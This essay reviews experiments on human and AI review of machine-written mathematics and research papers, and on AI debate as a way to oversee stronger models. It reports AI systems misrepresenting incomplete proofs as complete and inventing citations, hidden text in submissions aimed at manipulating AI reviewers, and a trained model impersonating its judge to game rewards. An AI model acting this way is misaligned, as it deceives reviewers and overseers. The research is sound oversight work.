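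ChatGPT's solution correctly showed that an equilibrium exists, which is the easy part. To show that there is only one, it used a published result about where the process can go from a given starting point. The solution treated that result as true for every starting point, when it covers only almost every one. The known equilibrium gives the set of exceptions probability zero, but a second equilibrium could give that set probability one, so a uniqueness proof has to deal with it.

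All three referees recommended rejection. Abouzaid and colleagues comment that the error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate". The property in question was labelled the "key point" in the solution, so a careful reader would have looked in the right place, but would also have needed to know the cited theorem well enough to notice that the word "almost" was missing.

ProofCouncil solved the same problem. Its solution proved a property of this kind instead of borrowing it, using an estimate that the referees had not seen applied in this way. All three called the solution essentially flawless, but they complained that it left some notation undefined and did not explain why the crucial lemma mattered. The incorrect proof of this problem did point the reader to its key step.

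### Careful where it was easy

The three examples fit a pattern that kept coming up in the referees' reports. The solutions covered routine parts in meticulous detail but skimmed over the hardest steps, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments" or a paper that didn't contain the claim. The UCLA solution to problem 9 justified one line by noting that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. ChatGPT's solution to problem 8 was lucid and covered easy material at length, but its argument for the crucial step was one vague paragraph citing important works in the field that had nothing to do with the claim.

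Authors conventionally leave only routine steps out of a proof. A referee who assumed the same of these AI proofs would have skipped the steps most likely to be wrong.

According to the editors' summaries, nine of the 22 failing solutions used a citation in place of a proof of a decisive step. One of these, from Momus, invented a definition of the main concept in problem 10 and credited it to a paper published before anyone had defined that concept in the generality needed. Checking references seems to have helped, though not reliably. Referees flagged citations that were incorrect or did not support the claim in seven of ChatGPT's ten solutions, but in only two of ProofCouncil's nine.

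Johannes Schmitt, a member of the ProofCouncil team, offers a partial explanation in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). He said that on some of the unsolved problems the systems seemed to lack one unexpected idea needed to close the last gap, while on others they had the right overall approach but couldn't carry out all the details. A system that lacks only the key idea can write the rest of the proof, but it must then either admit the gap or write something to cover it.

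Five of the 22 failing solutions included an open admission that they were incomplete, and all five came from harnesses. The summaries mention no such admission in ChatGPT's five failures. Its prompt had told it not to return until it had a complete proof, so it had no obvious way to report failure. The numbers are too small to show that the prompt made the difference, but asking only for a complete proof encourages a model to present an incomplete one as complete.

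Uneven detail is not enough to identify a wrong proof. All four solutions to problem 7 were correct, but they also explained standard facts at more length than necessary and left out some of the less standard arguments. Referees could use this pattern to decide where to read slowly, much as they can use sudden vagueness in a human author's paper. Both signs are equally easy to remove.

Even the correct solutions took a lot of work to check. One referee called the UCLA solution to problem 6 essentially flawless on a technical level but found its arguments so tangled and unmotivated that it was difficult to check line by line. Moskowitz reports that some correct solutions took hours to decipher, and Abouzaid counted the difficulty of checking among the main findings.

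### Where the referees disagreed

The editors mention two split recommendations in their summaries. In one, on ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1, one of the two referees wanted minor revisions and the other thought the solution essentially flawless. They agreed about the mathematics and differed over some confusing wording.

The other split, on ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8, was more serious. The solution cited a fact that isn't in the literature, and the referees debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the solution. They thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but found only some ideas for one. Referees also nearly split on ChatGPT's solution to problem 10. All three recommended major revisions, but one placed it between major revisions and rejection.

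The summaries mention two disagreements between referees, but there may have been more, since a summary need not mention every one. In neither case did one referee pass a solution that another failed, which is evidence against frequent individual lapses. Five of the failing solutions admitted to being incomplete. If two referees read each of the other 17, and each independently passed a faulty solution one time in ten, we would expect about three of the 17 to receive both a pass and a fail. The chance of no such split would be only about 3%.

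The referees weren't fully independent, however. They were in the same building, could ask each other questions, and evidently talked at length about at least one solution. Agreement also can't reveal an error that every referee missed.

### The referees as the standard

That last limitation affects all the results, because the referees' verdict is the only measure of whether a solution is correct. Some problems had a known yes-or-no answer, which exposed two Momus solutions that tried to prove the wrong one, but a known answer can't expose a bad proof of the right answer. The results therefore don't show how often the referees accept correct solutions or faulty ones. If one of the 17 passing solutions were wrong and all the failing ones were faulty, the referees would have passed one of 23 faulty solutions, or about 4%. The organisers have published the solutions, referee reports and logs,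 so other mathematicians can check whether any faulty solutions passed.

These referees also had advantages that ordinary referees lack. They were suggested by people who had already solved the problems, and they set aside two days for the work. Their reports compare the AI solutions with the human ones, so they apparently knew at least one correct route and where its difficulties were. On problem 2, one reviewer complained that "mine" was missing from the references, which suggests that Schwartz was refereeing solutions that had copied from him.

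The referees knew that a machine had written each solution, but not which system. They had reason to expect and check for invented references, whereas a journal referee may not know that a model drafted the paper. The experiment shows that well-chosen experts can find serious errors in machine-written proofs, including subtle ones, when they are forewarned and have enough time. It is weaker evidence of what a busy referee would find if they believed that a colleague wrote the text.

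Nobody trained any of the four systems on these referees' verdicts, but the harnesses did involve some selection because they used models to vet and improve their own answers. ProofCouncil used a council of three chatbots for this, and its developers had tuned it on 30 problems donated by other mathematicians. Any errors that survive such a process are more likely to be ones that a chatbot overlooks. The human referees still found major gaps in ProofCouncil's solutions to problems 8 and 10, which had passed the machine check.

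*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer UCLA system passed all ten of these problems, though one of the ten was only a partial result. A model judged the proofs instead of experts, so these passes do not mean the same thing as passes from expert reviewers.

### The third batch

The organisers repeated the test in October 2026 with ten new problems, five systems and about 30 referees. They made two changes relevant to the second batch's faults. Wrong answers now earned negative scores, so a system with no proof would do better to submit nothing. Anthropic's entry, Siege, left some problems unanswered. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) reports that referees also scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so that a single grade did not cover both a missing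 citation and a mathematical gap.

ProofCouncil, now built mainly on OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems, and Astra alone solved seven. First Proof (2026) announced each score as two higher than in the previous batch. ProofCouncil passed only six problems in June, so this comparison apparently also counts the one it lost to technical errors.

Citations had improved but were still weak, and referees judged them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions. A third of ProofCouncil's responses received negative average scores for exposition. Bad writing here usually did not indicate bad mathematics.

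Better systems make a referee's acceptance more reliable even if the referee gets no better at finding errors. Suppose referees accept 80% of correct solutions and 20% of incorrect ones. In the second batch, 17 of 39 solutions passed. If that was the true share of correct solutions, 76% of the solutions these referees accepted would be correct. At Astra's rate of seven correct solutions out of ten, the figure would be 90%. But a system that is usually right also gives referees a reason to check less carefully, as they do with established authors.

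The fifth system, Humanize, used Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download and run. Every solution Humanize submitted contained major errors. A referee who knew which system had produced a proof could reasonably start with some trust in one from ProofCouncil but not in one from Humanize. When a proof's machine author is undisclosed, a journal referee cannot tell which record applies.

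## Machine-written research papers under human review

Outside mathematics, most research papers report experiments. Reviewers have to judge for themselves whether the authors chose suitable data, measured the right thing and drew a reasonable conclusion, because these questions can't be settled by proof.

### Agents given unpublished questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. They gave each question to an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out a long task by itself, and asked for a paper good enough for the same conference. The researchers who had written the original submissions then reviewed the AI-written papers on a conference review form. Like the First Proof referees, they already knew where the difficulties were.

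Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional credit to rent processors, and web access. One question was whether changes to a language model's internal weights can control each of its personality traits separately. The other was how to build an alarm that warns, before anyone knows the right answers, that a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

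The agents did nearly all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Both papers mainly reported negative results. The traits paper found that, in a fair comparison, changing the weights worked no better than an existing method. The alarm paper concluded that the prediction model's internal signals offered no advantage, and recommended a simple test based on the model's outputs.

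David Africa, an author of the original traits paper, scored the agent's version 2 out of 6 (reject). Viet Nguyen gave the alarm paper a score of 1 (strong reject).

Nguyen objected mainly to the agent's conclusion that no internal signal would help, when it had tried only a few and found none that did. He called this a "proof by example" fallacy, though he didn't dispute the failures, since in his experience those signals don't work. He also recognised the recommended test as a version of one of two published methods, but couldn't tell which, because the main text and an appendix described different procedures. The test had beaten its rivals only on artificially altered data. On data that had changed naturally, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

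Africa criticised the choice of traits and the way the agent measured them. The five main traits, such as formal and cheerful, looked hand-picked, and the results did not extend to a set of ten. The agent had trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured success largely by counting words typical of that trait, so the method guaranteed some of the success.

Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow, even though Kirgis and colleagues had asked the agents for a more readable version. The papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

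### Would an outsider have noticed?

Most of these faults were visible without inside knowledge. Each agent could consult a language-model reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. It also flagged the hand-picked traits, the doubtful word count and the leap from six failed statistics to a general conclusion. It described the alarm as "off-the-shelf and weak", although Nguyen could name the papers the alarm resembled. Only one of Africa's complaints, that the agent had missed the point of the original paper, clearly depended on knowledge of his own project, and he noted that he wouldn't put it in a review.

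The machine reviewer never accepted a draft of either paper, so its reviews of good papers might contain similar criticisms. It listed the serious faults alongside many minor ones, and usually gave a "weak reject" where the human experts were harsher. Another automated tool recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues report no reviews by human experts from outside the two projects, so the evidence suggests but does not establish that an ordinary conference reviewer would have rejected the papers.

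The original authors may also have been biased, because they knew that a machine had written the papers, had their own preferred approaches, and were co-authors of the study. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. Still, the reviewers gave specific reasons that other experts can check, and the circular measure would be a problem whoever had written the paper.

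The papers were also unusually candid about their weaknesses. Nguyen said the alarm paper did an excellent job of stating its limitations. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when experiments failed, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the final papers. When the machine reviewer objected, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. A further run on the alarm question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also ended in a weak but honestly reported negative result. These rejections are therefore good evidence that experts can recognise poor machine-written research when its weaknesses are disclosed, but little evidence about whether they can recognise it when the work is optimised to hide them.

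### The AI Scientist at a workshop

A machine-written paper passed human review in 2025. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes ideas, writes and runs the code for experiments, and writes up the results. The researchers submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR conference workshop, with the organisers' agreement. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be machine-written, but not which ones.

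One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The workshop would have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The other two scored too low for acceptance.

The workshop's standard was fairly low. It accepted 70% of submissions (Clune, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*), while leading conferences accept 20% to 30%. Yamada and colleagues thought none of the three papers was good enough for a main conference, so their result is compatible with the rejections of the agents' papers.

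The researchers also chose which papers the reviewers saw. They picked three of the roughly 40 ideas the system produced, ran it several times on each, and submitted the best resulting manuscript. They compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. This was a reasonable way to test whether the system could pass review at least once, which was their aim, but it doesn't show how good its typical paper is.

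Other developers have reported acceptances. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) describes a system called Carl, which had three of four papers accepted in anonymous review, with varying amounts of human help. Kirgis and colleagues object that a developer can generate many papers cheaply and announce only the successes. Luck also affects which papers are accepted. NeurIPS repeated its two-committee experiment in 2021, and Kirgis and colleagues summarise the two trials as showing that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first had accepted.

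### What the workshop reviewers missed

The accepted paper was about whether a certain penalty during training helps a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts. The task was arithmetic with short expressions such as 3 + 4. The penalty didn't help, and the reviewers liked the paper's clear account of a negative result.

According to the paper, the network had not seen the 200 test expressions during training. But Yamada and colleagues inspected the code, generated the data ten more times, and found that on average about 57% of the test set was also in the training set.

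The real overlap was probably much higher. With the digits 1 to 9 and two operators, the published code can produce only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 expressions, so 1,000 random training examples should include more than 99% of them. Counting each repeated test expression only once and dividing by 200 gives about 57%, which may explain the lower figure. With almost no new combinations in the test, the experiment could hardly answer the paper's question either way.

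The text also described the penalty as applying to the network's hidden states, which carry information from one symbol to the next. The code applied it to the embeddings, which represent each symbol separately. One reviewer, who scored the paper 7 and was fairly confident, praised the idea of squeezing the hidden representations, and could hardly have known from the text that the code did something else. Another reviewer, who scored it 6, chose a confidence level indicating that they had quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

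Another error was visible in the paper itself. The text and a caption said that adding a component called attention made little difference to accuracy, but the graph showed 100% accuracy with attention and about 85% without. Neither of the two published reviews mentions this. (The third reviewer did not respond to a request to publish theirs.)

Yamada and colleagues still judged the paper technically sound and a borderline accept for the workshop. That seems generous, given that the paper's test set was mostly training data.

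### Machine and human reviewers at Agents4Science

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes a conference that Bianchi, Queen and colleagues organised in October 2025 for papers with an AI system as first author. They received 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4.0 also went to a human expert, who did not see the machine reviews. The organisers used both kinds of review to select 48 papers for acceptance.

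The machine reviewers' average scores varied widely, from 2.30 for GPT-5 to 3.0 for Claude and 4.23 for Gemini. On the 79 papers that a human also scored, GPT-5's scores differed from the human's by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. One paper was "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless" according to Gemini's review, while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had either not finished the experiments or shown only the positive results.

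The organisers also ran an automated search for every reference, and in 142 of the 253 papers it found no match for at least one. A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is invented, but some human co-authors said that many of the references their models produced were invented or barely relevant. Another automated check found two papers with text intended to manipulate the machine reviewers, and the organisers accepted neither.

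The conference gives little evidence about how often human reviewers accept faulty work, because they saw only papers that the machine reviewers had already approved and, unlike in the medical trials, nobody had planted errors in them. Human guidance may have helped papers get accepted, since those whose authors reported at least 95% AI contribution at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but 14.9% of accepted papers. However, authors estimated their own contributions, and those who guided the AI more closely may also have been better researchers.

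### Polished writing as evidence

Reviewers have long treated careful writing as some evidence of careful research. However, Kusumegi and colleagues found that although papers with more complex prose are usually more likely to be published, the reverse is true of papers that language models apparently helped to write. How much we can infer from this about research quality depends on how they detected the models' help and how they measured writing and quality.

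Their data covered January 2018 to June 2024 and came from three archives: arXiv (1.2 million preprints, many in physics, mathematics and computing), SSRN (676,000, mostly in social science and law) and bioRxiv (221,000 in biology). To detect abstracts written with a model's help, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies of the two versions. They then looked for the GPT-3.5 pattern in later abstracts.

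The method builds on work by Liang, Manning and Zou (2025), who used shifts in word frequency to estimate how common model-modified text was across large collections of papers. An individual abstract contains far fewer words, so the detector must misclassify some papers. Random mistakes would usually shrink a difference between the groups rather than create one. But because the detector tends to miss heavily edited text, the detected group probably contains too many authors who pasted text in unchanged, who may also have been less careful with their research.

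Kusumegi and colleagues measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is based on sentence length and syllables per word, and reversed it so that harder text scored higher. This is a poor measure of good writing, since a clear explanation in short sentences would get a low score. The pattern also held for promotional language and for one grammatical feature, so it is less likely to be an artefact of the Flesch score. None of the three is a measure of how well a paper explains its argument.

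The researchers measured quality mainly by whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, which is too soon for many slow journals. They adjusted for field and month of posting, and conference scores, which don't depend on this delay, showed the same reversal. But some reviewers may have given papers low scores because the prose sounded machine-written rather than because the research was weak.

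The authors' first language could also matter. *Bridging Language Barriers* (Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell, 2025) reports that language models increased the complexity of writing by non-native English speakers. If some of these writers already had more trouble getting published, for example because editors didn't know their universities, complex model-assisted prose might indicate who wrote a paper rather than how good it was.

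These objections weaken the claim that complex prose from a model is a sign of poor research. They matter less for the more modest claim that polished prose is no longer much evidence of good research. Suppose 30% of papers are correct, and that 80% of correct papers and 40% of incorrect ones are well written. A well-written paper then has a 46% chance of being correct. If language models raise those shares to 95% and 90%, the chance falls to 31%, barely above the 30% for a paper chosen at random.

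Bad writing isn't a reliable sign of a wrong argument either. The agents' papers were hard to read and poorly argued, but many badly written proofs in First Proof's third batch were correct. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions instead. The experiment with the Nobel laureate's paper shows that an author's name can already strongly affect reviewers.

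### Checking more than the text

Reviewers can get better evidence from the code and data behind a paper. The AI Scientist's data-generating function was only a few lines long, and a programmer could see from it that the training and test expressions came from the same small pool. Comparing the code with the text also showed that the penalty applied to the embeddings. When a paper contradicts itself, a reviewer with the raw data could recalculate the result. For example, one Agents4Science submission gave the same statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table.

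Human reviewers often skip inspecting code and checking claims against the literature when time is short, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). Code can also mislead, as the programs in Wen's experiment did.

Running the code again is a limited check because it can reproduce a mistake. The agents' code included a script that reproduced all their results, but this did not fix the circular measure or the hasty conclusion. Changing the experiment is more useful, and in the attention experiment it showed that the perfect score mostly reflected an easy task. When Yamada and colleagues repeated that experiment with the original digits, they got 100% accuracy again. With the numbers 10 to 19, accuracy was 56%, and the network without attention fell from 85% to 0%.

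Reviewers can use logs to find what a paper leaves out. The traits agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent rejected six approaches within its first 14 hours and never tried another. With a complete log of the AI Scientist's runs, reviewers could likewise see how many manuscripts the researchers had passed over before choosing one. But software has to record the logs automatically, because a summary written by the agent could mislead reviewers too.

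Reviewers can also ask authors to predict the result of a test that nobody has run yet. Like a clinical trial's registration, a recorded prediction doesn't change when someone rewrites the paper. A suitable test of the alarm would be whether it detects falling accuracy on new real-world data, and Nguyen did ask for more experiments on such data. New experiments can take a lot of computing, though, since the agents' own had taken hundreds of hours of processor time. A bad argument can also lead to a correct prediction. Nguyen would have predicted that the agent's signals would fail, and they did, but it didn't follow that every other signal would fail too.

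## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

Reviewers often miss errors they could have recognised, such as the contradiction between a graph and the text in the AI Scientist's workshop paper. An opponent with a reason to look for errors could point them out. In AI debate, two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either system decides which answer is right.

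### How a debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems each state an answer, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge picks the system that gave the most true, useful information, and training rewards the winner.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she loses. Suggesting Hawaii wouldn't help her, because she would be admitting that Alaska was the wrong answer.

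Alice's point about the passport would have misled the judge if the debate had stopped there. The debate is also short because neither side lists everything relevant to the choice. Each replies only to the other's last point, until they reach a point the judge can settle.

Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An opponent needs only one good objection to defeat a false claim. For example, an opponent can refute the false key step in Weber's flawed proof about primes just by mentioning the number 9. If most lies are this easy to expose, systems trained to win debates will do best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether their claim holds in a given setting.

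In theory, a short debate can settle a very long calculation. Suppose Alice says that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168, and the judge has time to test only one number. Alice must say how many primes lie in each half of the range. She says 95 up to 500, which is correct, and 74 above it. Her opponent, Bob, has counted 73 in the upper half, so he challenges her 74, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, such as 961, which Alice counted as prime. The judge can confirm that 961 is 31 × 31.

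Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If both sides play perfectly and the judge is an efficient computer program, debate can solve any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. The proof puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, so Bob can always work out which half is wrong.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two programs debated what digit a picture showed, revealing it to a simple image classifier one pixel at a time. With six pixels visible, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The programs could choose which pixels to reveal but could not invent any. They say that debate works only if debaters can't fake the evidence they reveal.

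### The first experiments with human judges

Early tests of debate on people found no benefit. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The writers argued for either the right or the wrong answer to questions about each story, and chose up to three short passages as evidence. 194 online workers then had 90 seconds with a story to choose between two answers.

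The workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the selected passages. Adding the arguments to the passages did not help. The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so they couldn't rebut them. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without arguments as with them.

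Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used the same collection of questions under conditions more favourable to debate. The only parts of the story the judges saw were quotations that the debaters chose and the software marked as genuine. The judges could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team.

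The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The adviser has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Consultancy is meant to represent the worst case of training a system on a single judge's approval, where the system learns to persuade whether or not it is right.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and they revealed only 3.5% of the story. The difference in accuracy was barely significant, and the researchers began collecting consultancies several months after debates, with a somewhat different set of participants.

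Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of all the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debates, an opponent could quote that evidence, so judges made mistakes for other reasons. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could reply. More skilled debaters and more patient judges might avoid many of these mistakes.

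When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate gave no advantage over consultancy (78% accuracy, compared with 80%). GPT-4 repeated its quotations and was poor at answering its opponent. It was also bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

### Why more persuasive debaters helped

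Any kind of review is harder when someone arguing for a false answer is more persuasive, so debate has to keep working as the debaters improve. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this on questions from the same collection. Their strongest debater, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a language model that had not read the story picked the draft it expected to persuade the judge. Hackenburg and colleagues used much the same method on their political chatbots, which made the replies more persuasive and slightly less accurate.

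Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of varying strength from four models and ranked them in a tournament. They had copies of the same model debate each other, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. The judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but in consultancy it was less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive.

Selection made both debaters more convincing, but it helped the one with the right answer more. This is probably because a story contains more support for the right answer, so writing more drafts gives an honest debater more chances to find a decisive passage. A dishonest debater can improve its wording but can't quote real support that the story doesn't contain, and its opponent can quote the passages it leaves out. Consistent with this explanation, stronger debaters used longer quotations and invented fewer.

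A consultant has no opponent to supply the missing passages. Khan and colleagues also suggest that models trained on human approval already argue well for right answers, so selection could improve their arguments for wrong answers more.

The result depended heavily on the quotations. Software marked each one as verified or unverified, and the researchers told the judge to trust only verified ones. The AI judge became less accurate in both debate and consultancy when the researchers allowed arguments but no quotations. It was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. The debaters' arguments therefore helped the wrong side on balance, which fits Parrish's finding that readers benefited from the passages but not from the arguments.

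Khan and colleagues ran this comparison only with their 16-draft debaters, so it doesn't show whether more persuasive debaters would still have helped without quotations. They doubt that debate would work without verified evidence, because a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which its answer was right.

In research, a reference the reviewer can open, a calculation they can repeat or a counterexample they can test is the equivalent of a verified quotation. An opponent could have exposed the invented theorem in First Proof by opening the paper ChatGPT cited. This kind of evidence is harder to use against a vague appeal to "standard arguments".

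Human judges were more accurate than AI judges. Khan and colleagues selected 21 human judges, who were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. GPT-4 Turbo was right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. But the human judges saw only the strongest debaters, so the finding that persuasiveness improves accuracy comes entirely from AI judges.

Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy. This is surprising, since Katz found the flaw in Wiles's proof by asking about steps he couldn't follow. Perhaps the opponent already raises most of the points a judge would ask about. Questions did seem to help AI judges in consultancy, where wrong advisers became less persuasive with more rounds.

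### Easy and hard comparisons

Half of consultants argue for the wrong answer, so a judge who always believes them will score 50%. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael objected that the AI judge in an earlier consultancy result had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. The fall in accuracy with stronger consultants may therefore be due more to a gullible judge than to consultancy itself.

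Michael and two colleagues tried to correct this by training a judge to give well-calibrated probabilities (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). They also trained the debaters to win, rather than only selecting among their drafts. The judge again became more accurate as the debaters improved, though only by about 4%. This judge also saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

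Consultancy remains an easy benchmark for debate to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Sudhir and colleagues have criticised its use as a benchmark and propose instead measuring how much a method rewards telling the truth. A harder test is whether judges do better with a debate than when they answer the question alone.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy and with the judge answering alone, using weaker language models as judges. The tasks included mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was assigned a side at random. But according to a later summary in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate did not significantly beat the judge answering alone when the debaters had no information that the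 judge lacked.

This matters for refereeing because a referee already has the whole paper. A debate about a proof can therefore help only by pointing to a step the referee would have skipped, or by explaining why the step fails.

### Newer tests with people

More recent experiments test judges on subjects they already have opinions about. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 points.

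In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online and asked each about a scientific or technological development that few people know well. One question was whether a supersonic aircraft accident in 2000 happened on a commercial or a test flight. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing answers, in three turns of at most 100 words each, and the participant answered again. The researchers chose topics and participants so that about half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic.

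Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, in the consultancy group. The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate, because the debate group started unusually low. Random guessing after the debate would have been expected to raise its accuracy to 50%.

Two other groups also answered immediately before and after reading a debate, then discussed it with other judges. Across all three groups, the published percentages imply that accuracy rose from about 48% to about 59%. Debate seems to have helped, but people were still wrong about four times in ten. Khan's judges were wrong about one time in eight, but they had verified quotations from a story that settled the question.

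Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after. Confidence was more useful, because among participants who read a debate on the question they answered, those who were at least 75% confident afterwards were right 74% of the time.

Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges on the same questions. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could have been chance.

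### Training with an opponent

Most of these experiments used debaters that had not been trained to beat the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters to do this on difficult mathematics problems with known answers. The judge was a weaker model that stayed the same throughout.

When the judge saw only the solution, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. By 30% through training, about 90% of the model's solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge accepted more and more solutions while the share with correct answers fell. Similarly, Wen's human judges approved more of a trained model's work even though the work had not improved.

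The researchers then had the same model also play a critic, rewarded for getting the judge to reject the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and held up as training continued. Training with the answer key gave 77.3%. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

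The critic also learned to persuade. With no word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. A judge persuaded by such a critic rejects correct solutions, which lowers s. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error.

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. Later it rarely did, even when told to confirm correct solutions, because training rewarded attacks that worked. A trained critic's objection is therefore not in itself evidence of an error, and the judge has to check whether it is right.

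With an even weaker judge, the critic routinely invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, although the replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used selection as a less resource-intensive substitute for training in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). On ten programming problems, choosing the solution that a weak judge liked best made correct solutions less likely. Showing the judge a criticism of each solution removed this effect, and picking the most damaging criticism instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference. If that holds more widely, a reviewer may get most of the benefit from an ordinary critic not trained to win. But the main experiments covered only 28 problems, and on formal proofs a further round of replies made the results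 worse.

### Would it help an expert?

The judges in all these experiments were laypeople, students or language models, so we don't know how much debate would help an expert referee. The best clue comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), where judges saw both the problem and the proposed answer, as a referee does. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

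By this standard, the critics available in June 2026 would have added little to the review of First Proof's second batch, because ProofCouncil's own chatbots had already missed the major gaps in its solutions to problems 8 and 10.

The condition may be too strict for human reviewers, though, because they get tired and skip pages. The *BMJ*'s reviewers missed many errors that they would surely have recognised if someone had pointed to the right paragraph. A critic who knows less than the referee could still help by reading everything, as the junior researchers did with their checklist. The critic would also raise false alarms, as they did, and a referee with ten hours for a paper can't investigate many of those.

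A natural test would be to plant errors in some papers and leave others sound, then give half the referees a critic's report and the author's reply. Unlike the *BMJ* trials, this test would measure acceptance rates for both flawed and sound papers.

### Arguments that nobody can refute

Even a very capable debater may be unable to say where an opponent's argument goes wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) call this the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument made of plausible steps. At least one step is false, but neither side can say which.

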